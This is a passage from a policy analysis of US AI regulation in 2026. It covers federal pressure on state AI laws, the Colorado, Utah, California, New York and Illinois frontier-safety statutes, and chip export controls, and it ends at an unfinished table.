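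Those two months passed without a rule. On 3 September, NTIA issued a notice that let states spend some of the remainder on new construction but deferred the AI condition, according to *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), also from Broadband Breakfast. Six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, then pressed the department for the missing guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). By late November, Nebraska had received roughly $57 million of its $405 million, and Bamer wrote in *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers* that the rest "may or may not come".

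State legislators reacted to the threat anyway. Missouri had $900 million at stake when Senator Joe Nicola proposed a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm caused by AI. "It will literally cost us $900 million in non-deployment funds," said Louis Riggs, a Republican representative. Nicola said he would ask the White House for feedback, hoping to ease its opposition. In Louisiana, representatives said they had pulled or stopped work on four bills after the Republican governor's office told them the White House opposed the legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) gathers these accounts from local newspapers.

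Publishing the list might have weakened the threat. NTIA's chief of staff said the agency wanted to target only "a handful" of states, so most legislatures would have learned they had little to fear, and the few states that lost money could have sued. Until Commerce publishes the list, a cautious legislator has to assume that any AI bill might count against the state, and states have no final decision to challenge in court. The delay has helped the threat last, though the department may just be slow, since it also has not settled how the money may be used.

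California's experience with other broadband grant terms suggests what might happen once a condition becomes definite. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reported that a $1.42 billion construction grant would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. California took the money, but its utilities commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. A state can accept a grant and dispute its terms, but it risks a later fight over both the money and the law.

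### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC's task comes closest to frontier safety law, because a federal disclosure standard could displace the reports and safety frameworks that California and New York require. It is also the least advanced, since its deadline depends on Commerce's list. If the FCC begins, it will have to find authority over AI models in statutes that Congress wrote for communication by wire and radio. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), an appeals court struck down the agency's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat traffic equally. The court held that the FCC could not forbid states to impose such rules after giving up its own authority to impose them.

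The FTC has authority over AI companies because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in most industries. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes how the agency would apply that ban. The FTC argues that because companies market AI as a tool for solving problems, consumers expect the most accurate output the system can reasonably give. A company therefore deceives users if it deliberately steers outputs towards some other goal without telling them. In the FTC's view, this is true even when a state law has pressed the company to do it, and federal law impliedly preempts the state law to the extent of the conflict.

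The FTC Act contains no express preemption clause, so preemption depends on that conflict, and the FTC's reasoning suggests how a company could avoid it. The agency accepts that a company can change what consumers reasonably expect, and BCLP (2026), a law firm, notes that the statement emphasizes disclosure over outright prohibition. A company could usually obey both governments by adjusting its model to comply with a state anti-bias law and telling its users. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, also finds little real argument for implied preemption in the document. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, objects on constitutional grounds that the policy would make the FTC "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate".

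The FTC accepted comments on the statement until 31 July, as TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, had urged, though it had no duty to do so. Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as "proposed" on 29 November, and the FTC appears not to have finalised it. Even a final version would barely affect frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety plan does not change a model's answers. Anti-discrimination laws are more exposed. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) names the Illinois Human Rights Act and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act as possible further targets.

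The FTC's main example was Colorado's AI Act of 2024. By the time the commission voted, Colorado had already replaced it.

### Colorado replaces its AI Act

The 2024 act, SB24-205, dealt with discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions in areas such as jobs, education and healthcare. From 30 June 2026, developers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination and disclose how they did it. Companies that used the systems would have had to carry out annual impact assessments.

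xAI sued on 9 April. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarises its complaint. xAI argued that the act would force it to retrain or constrain its Grok model to match the state's views on fairness, in violation of the First Amendment. It also invoked the dormant Commerce Clause, because the act would apply to a system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it.

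Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed. The department made a different argument, under the Equal Protection Clause. The act required companies to guard against unequal outcomes between groups but exempted AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that this compelled and authorised discrimination by race and sex. A victory on that ground would have been of little use against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which do not regulate how models treat different groups.

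No court ruled on either complaint before Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued. The new law is narrower and relies mainly on giving people notice of automated decisions. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado had been retreating from its original AI act for two years before the lawsuits. Polis, a Democrat, told legislators of his "reservations" when he signed it in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). In August 2025, months before the executive order, the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. Texas had also begun with a bill like Colorado's and enacted a much narrower one. Colorado's legislators also faced a deadline, because their 2026 session ended in mid-May and the old act would have taken effect before the next one. The suits made another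 postponement less attractive and probably strengthened those who wanted a weaker law, but they do not explain why the governor and much of the legislature already wanted to change it.

Nor did the state stop regulating AI. It also passed a law to protect minors who use chatbots, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

### Utah drops HB 286

Utah's case is simpler because it involved no lawsuit. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Its child protection plan applied to chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach and that had a million monthly users.

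On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader in the Utah senate: "We are categorically opposed to Utah HB 286." It called the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast, which takes the letter's wording from The Next Web, says the White House helped stop it.

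It is reasonable, though not certain, to conclude that the White House's letter helped defeat the Utah bill. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and many bills fail because time runs out. But the letter went to the leader of the chamber where the bill then failed, and it called the bill "unfixable", which ruled out the usual remedy of amending it. The White House also rejected the whole bill, including the child protection plan, although its order had promised that any legislative proposal would leave child safety to the states.

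Republican voters do not seem to have held the dispute against Fiefia, though the race was not a referendum on AI. In June he beat the sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. If he wins the general election, he will have a vote in the chamber where HB 286 died.

### Which states gave way

California, New York and Illinois kept regulating AI after the order. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later, on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois later became the first state to require independent audits of frontier models. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite the president's warning, though often with narrower bills than before.

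Party explains much of the difference. In Utah and Louisiana, the White House could work through Republican leaders who had reasons to stay on good terms with the president. A Democratic governor has fewer such reasons and may gain from a public quarrel with him. The states also had different shares of their budgets at stake. Missouri's $900 million is nearly 2 percent of its annual budget of about $50 billion. California would lose perhaps $440 million, the gap between its original BEAD allocation and its construction grant, or less than 0.2 percent of its budget.

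Democratic-controlled states can still give in to federal pressure. California legislators abandoned a bill to cap broadband prices for low-income households after NTIA warned that it could endanger the state's BEAD funding. That warning was specific, came from the agency that held the money, and concerned the broadband programme itself. None of this has been true so far of the threat over AI laws in California.

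Pressure can therefore work without a court victory, and its effect is probably larger than the number of defeated bills suggests, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. It has worked mainly against proposals in states allied with the president. It has not removed a frontier safety law, and the developers that Utah's HB 286 would have covered still have to comply with California's. In Utah, the White House prevented a Republican version of such a law, which would have made the subject harder to dismiss as a Democratic project. The White House will also have fewer friendly governors after the November 2026 elections. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, according to Lau and colleagues.

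## How state frontier laws spread and converge

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and much of the wording is identical. Political scientists call this spread "policy diffusion," in which one government's adoption of a policy makes others more likely to adopt it. The White House has pressed states not to pass such laws, and Congress may still preempt them, but legislatures continued to borrow the same text from one another in 2026.

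### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The first bill in this series was California's SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost when a smaller model might be just as dangerous.

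Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which cites the experts' report. The statute, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), kept the vetoed bill's compute threshold but dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and the audit. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, such as how they define dangerous capabilities and protect model weights.

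SB 53 lets companies decide the content of those commitments and penalizes them up to $1 million for breaking them, so a developer can comply easily by promising little. Newsom still presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### New York and Illinois adopt the text

New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act three months before California passed SB 53. The New York bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. According to *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, it would have banned developers from releasing any model they found to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $30 million.

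Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment repealed the original article and replaced much of it with text from California's law. The amendment also removed the release ban and lowered the maximum fine to $3 million.

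A cross-reference in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still follows the structure of California's SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This requirement is in the law's transparency section, so the law's exemption from public records requests refers to that section. New York moved the requirement to its reporting section, but its exemption still refers to the transparency section. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a journalist could use it to argue that the summaries are public.

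The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, took its framework and transparency duties from California, and its ownership statement and penalties from New York. It added an annual audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The audit clause, now law in Illinois, closely follows SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Both texts call for a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

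The table compares the three laws that put duties on developers and marks the wording that each took from an earlier one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | California's wording | California's wording |
| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | California's wording | California's wording |
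| Required documents | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Mostly California's wording; adds an ownership statement every two years | Mostly California's wording; New York's ownership statement, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual from 2028; close to the wording of SB 1047 |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
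| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general, as in California | Attorney general, as in California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | New York's amounts |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

Lawyers have sometimes overstated how far Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an anonymous channel for worried employees, with monthly updates, as an Illinois addition, but SB 53 already required one. SB 53 also lets courts award legal fees to whistleblowers who win and makes the company disprove retaliation once an employee has shown a link. SB 315 leaves both protections to Illinois's general whistleblower law.

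### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the people who check AI companies. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, 2026). The January version of the bill would also have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission (California Senate Rules Committee, 2026), but the final law does not create one. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

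SB 813, California's plan to accredit auditors ("verification organisations"), expressly does not require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. Illinois requires audits but does not accredit auditors.

The two states' laws could complement each other. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify in Illinois, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A Californian designation would be an obvious credential, but it may come too late for the first Illinois audits. California's criteria are not due until 1 January 2028, and SB 813 sets no date for the first designation.

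### How the text travels

State frontier laws spread partly through advocacy groups. In California, outside organisations can officially sponsor a bill, which means they promote it and often help to draft it. The sponsors of SB 53 were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). Encode also supported the RAISE Act. A group with a tested draft can offer it to a legislator in another state, who may have only a handful of staff and a session of a few months.

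Illinois legislators copied directly from California's SB 53. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Representative Kimberly Du Buclet, took SB 53's title and turned CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, into "ILCompute". The first *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill of February 2026, also included ILCompute. Another Illinois bill repeated some of SB 53's legislative findings almost word for word. SB 315 kept the title of Edly-Allen's bill but left out the computing cluster and the findings.

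Some state bills followed a model other than California's. Illinois state representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, proposed a "public safety and child protection plan" for frontier developers and large chatbot providers in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed the same combination in Utah's HB 286. The similarity suggests that the bills came from a shared draft that appealed to both parties.

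There is less evidence about legislators' own networks. The 203 state lawmakers who jointly opposed a federal freeze in June 2026 were clearly in contact, and a multistate working group on AI had met for years before that. But the working group's clearest influence was on anti-discrimination bills like Colorado's, and there is no public evidence that it shared SB 53's text with New York or Illinois.

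Governors had their own reasons to match California. Hochul could accept a law that developers were already preparing to obey, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker could present his law as part of a national effort. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes a push for a state-driven framework "in lieu of federal regulations".

Developers also prefer matching rules, because a company usually writes one safety framework for all its markets. It trains one model and can hardly apply different risk thresholds to users in different states. All three laws let a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a new model, so one system card can meet this requirement in all three states. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to go further and treat companies as compliant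 if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly contained a very similar clause, but SB 315 accepts only federal standards.

### Is this a California effect?

The political scientist David Vogel named the California effect in his book *Trading Up* (1995). California had set stricter limits on car exhaust than other states, and its market was too large for carmakers to abandon. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and other governments raised their standards. Vogel argues that a large market with strict rules can lead other jurisdictions to tighten theirs, contrary to the common fear that competition for business drives standards down.

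The frontier laws fit only part of this theory. California's text did spread, and a second law in the same words was less of a burden for companies already preparing to comply with the first. But New York weakened its law to align with California's SB 53, giving up a release ban and much larger fines that its legislature had passed. Illinois then went beyond California by adding the audit. States have less room for such additions in car emissions law, because federal law lets them adopt California's standards only if they copy them exactly.

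Vogel's theory also predicts that companies will change what they do outside California. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and described it as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Publishing one framework for several regulators fits Vogel's prediction. Anthropic kept its older voluntary safety policy as a separate document.

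It is harder to say how much of this California caused. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported enough. The EU's code of practice had also called for a similar document since August 2025. SB 53 did clearly change the frameworks' legal status, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework now violates California law, wherever the model's users are.

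No state appears to have publicly enforced its frontier law by early December 2026. Only California could have enforced a framework duty, since New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and the Illinois framework duty in January 2028. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such cases are awkward for an attorney general because the company wrote the framework and can dispute its meaning.

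### Clauses that accept a federal standard

All three laws accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, but not for the same duties.

SB 53's clause on federal standards covers only incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it addresses catastrophic risk and its incident reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then comply with SB 53's incident reporting section by declaring that it will follow the designated standard. It must still publish its framework and transparency reports under state law.

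California could also use the clause to make otherwise voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Once a developer chooses to comply through a designated document, it violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow that document. New York copied this arrangement and also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report when it submits the report to the federal government.

Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act if the standard addressed catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and required independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The federal audits would also have to cover incident reporting, although the state's own audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not qualify if Illinois applied this requirement literally, because the bill's annual audit checks only whether a developer follows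 its own framework.

SB 53 also defers to the federal government in how its definitions are updated. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions and align them with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. The legislature would still have to enact any change, and the change would not bind New York or Illinois.

### How much of a patchwork

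An item-by-item comparison of the state frontier laws gives little support to the complaint that they form a patchwork. California's SB 53 has 31 entries across its lists of catastrophic harms and exclusions, incident types, framework topics and transparency report contents. The New York and Illinois laws include all 31 in the same order, with only small changes of wording.

This count leaves out important differences. An audit may cost a company more than many of the listed items combined, and companies will have to file separately with three agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine advise developers to plan for state-specific requirements, although they think the states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as essentially a national framework.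 Latham & Watkins expect companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before the audits begin.

The complaint is stronger against state AI law as a whole. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, but only SB 53 and the RAISE Act were comprehensive frontier safety laws. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws that year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) distinguishes frontier bills from those on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. These other laws can affect thousands of ordinary businesses, and they have no common text comparable to SB 53's.

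The frontier laws could still diverge. None of them refers to the others, so an amendment to California's law doesn't change New York's. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without another legislative vote. California and Illinois have prevented such divergence within their own borders by overriding local rules. Illinois bars its cities from regulating frontier models at all, and many state lawmakers oppose the same kind of restriction when Congress proposes it for states.

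### What the states can check

A state needs technical staff to judge whether a developer's safety claims are true. California and Illinois gave this work to emergency agencies, which usually handle disasters such as earthquakes and floods. New York's separate office looks better equipped, because it can make rules and bill large developers for its costs. None of the three laws gives officials the power to test a model themselves or to stop a release because the model is dangerous.

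The penalties are also modest, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face them. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets a civil penalty only for large developers. New York and Illinois copied this restriction from SB 53.

Secrecy makes outside scrutiny difficult. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full versions for five years, but SB 53 does not specifically entitle the Office of Emergency Services to see them. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. The public will get annual summaries with companies' names removed, the first due in California from January 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may struggle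 to include useful detail without identifying the companies.

Models that a company uses only internally are harder still to oversee. A developer must produce a transparency report when it makes a model available to others, so a model that only its own researchers use doesn't require one. SB 53 partly fills this gap. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. Under SB 53, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, whereas in New York and Illinois the agency must agree. In every case, the summary can only be as informative as the developer's own assessment. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to compare the summaries with the internal documents behind them.

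## How chip export controls divide power among agencies, Congress and allies

State frontier AI laws put duties on companies that train models. US export controls apply to the chips those companies need, so they can constrain a Chinese developer that no American legislature could regulate directly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 largely lets the executive branch decide, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which chips need a licence and who gets one. The Biden administration used that power to tighten the controls, and the Trump administration has loosened some and tightened others. In early December 2026, Congress was close to taking back part of that power.

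### How a control works

BIS's chip controls start with a threshold for total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 and H200 perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives their TPP as 15,832. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence for China, as do some slower chips with high performance for their area.

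How much a licence requirement restricts sales depends on BIS's review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review, or a presumption of denial. BIS can open or close a market by changing this policy without changing the threshold. Companies on the Entity List need a licence even for goods that others in their country can buy without one. BIS can also send an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. It used one in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within the limits, but relented that summer.

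End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the chips. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of a restricted use. Export law counts being aware that such a use is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions.

Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia never pass through the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still brings them under American law. The rule covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on American equipment, as almost every advanced chip factory does. A chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Taiwanese firm that ships Taiwanese-made servers to Malaysia may therefore need permission from Washington.

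### From the 2022 rules to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. BIS has said they aim to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". The rules were based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, which is a chip's performance relative to its area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch chips sent to China through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

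The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that it required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception, most others faced national caps, and China and other sensitive destinations faced a presumption of denial. The same rule included the Biden administration's controls on model weights. If it had lasted, the United States would have influenced how fast computing power for AI grew almost everywhere.

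In May 2025, after industry and allies protested, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of the text until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), during those months companies could not tell how much of BIS's older guidance still applied.

### Licences for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Officials had apparently concluded that controlled sales would slow China's efforts to replace American chips without giving up the US lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips with case-by-case review.

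Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 sales to China. They could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers or reduce the supply available to those customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government would also collect 25 percent. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the chips had to enter the United States from Taiwan and be charged an import duty before going on to China. This route reportedly made Beijing suspect that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

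On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish the licensing records, which showed the public the scale of the approvals. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips companies had asked to sell, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). His criticism is strongest for Tencent, because the Pentagon listed the other three only after BIS had approved their chips.

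The records marked every approved order as "not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. One reason was that Chinese firms had held back after guidance from their government. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, and said in November that it had stopped shipping.

Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia's quarterly figure cannot include all of them, because that would put the price at $4,000 each, a fraction of what an H200 costs. Whatever the exact number, an American licence does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing can also refuse the chips.

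### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. A 2023 rule barred sellers from sending chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether this included renting. BIS had earlier advised that a company providing only computing capacity is not exporting anything.

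An interim rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026, and that took effect three days later, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres. If an operator will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt first.

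Twelve million TPP is the combined capacity of about 758 H100s or H200s. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster that size would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The limit therefore covers rentals far smaller than a frontier developer needs. It also seems inconsistent with the H200 policy, under which BIS had approved direct sales to China of more than 1,100 times as many chips.

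Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 2,000 H200s made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule makes the chips subject to US law, and the seller needs a licence because the November rule also restricts chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. If the buyer had an American parent, the seller would not need that licence as long as it reported the shipment. The seller must also ask who will rent the chips. Chinese customers could rent 700 of them, about 11 million TPP, without crossing the data-centre threshold, but renting all 2,000 to those customers would require a licence even if the buyer were American-owned.

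The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, where a Chinese company can still rent chips. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the seller reports the arrangement. A Chinese company could try to rent small numbers of chips from many unconnected data centres, though it would struggle to train one large model that way.

The rule may also exceed the agency's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to control remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that renting has been illegal since 2023 where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity, and it urges violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls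 BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". BIS has clearer authority to restrict new shipments of chips, which are plainly exports, than to tell a foreign operator how to use chips it already owns. Operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

### Megaspeed and the Entity List

BIS can be slow to use its most direct power, the Entity List, as it was with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once a major Nvidia customer. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

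The listing followed weeks of press coverage and a public complaint from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that Commerce "had the pen". Commerce agents had spent months on the case before it passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the transfer came after Nvidia's lawyers contacted officials. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the transfer.

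BIS listed six other companies on the same day, including Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. McGuire found a possible gap in Megaspeed's listing, which lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that other rules already prohibit sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

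Investigations abroad also depend on the host government. US and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed together in 2025, and Singapore is conducting its own investigation. BIS can cut off a foreign company's supplies on its own, but it needs local help to search the company's premises.

### Controls as bargaining items

The November rule revealed a split within the administration. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. Trump publicly backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick against Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but the Treasury and the council had prevailed on chip rentals.

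The president can also give up controls in exchange for something else. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which stopped buyers from avoiding a listing by setting up subsidiaries. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

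New listings also became rare. In March 2025 BIS added about 80 companies at once, more than 50 of them in China, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. BIS added none between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*, which draws on Reuters, reports that officials held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing.

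Although a president may reasonably give up one control to secure something more valuable, the companies on the waiting list had been flagged as national security risks, and the trade truce did not reduce those risks. China also learned that it could negotiate over American security rules.

### What the defence bill would change

Congress is trying to write some chip controls into the annual defence bill so that the president cannot remove them alone. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add three new chip measures to the next defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. The Megaspeed affair then led the leaders of both parties to support the three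 measures.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not released the final text by the next day, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

| Bill | Main provisions | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
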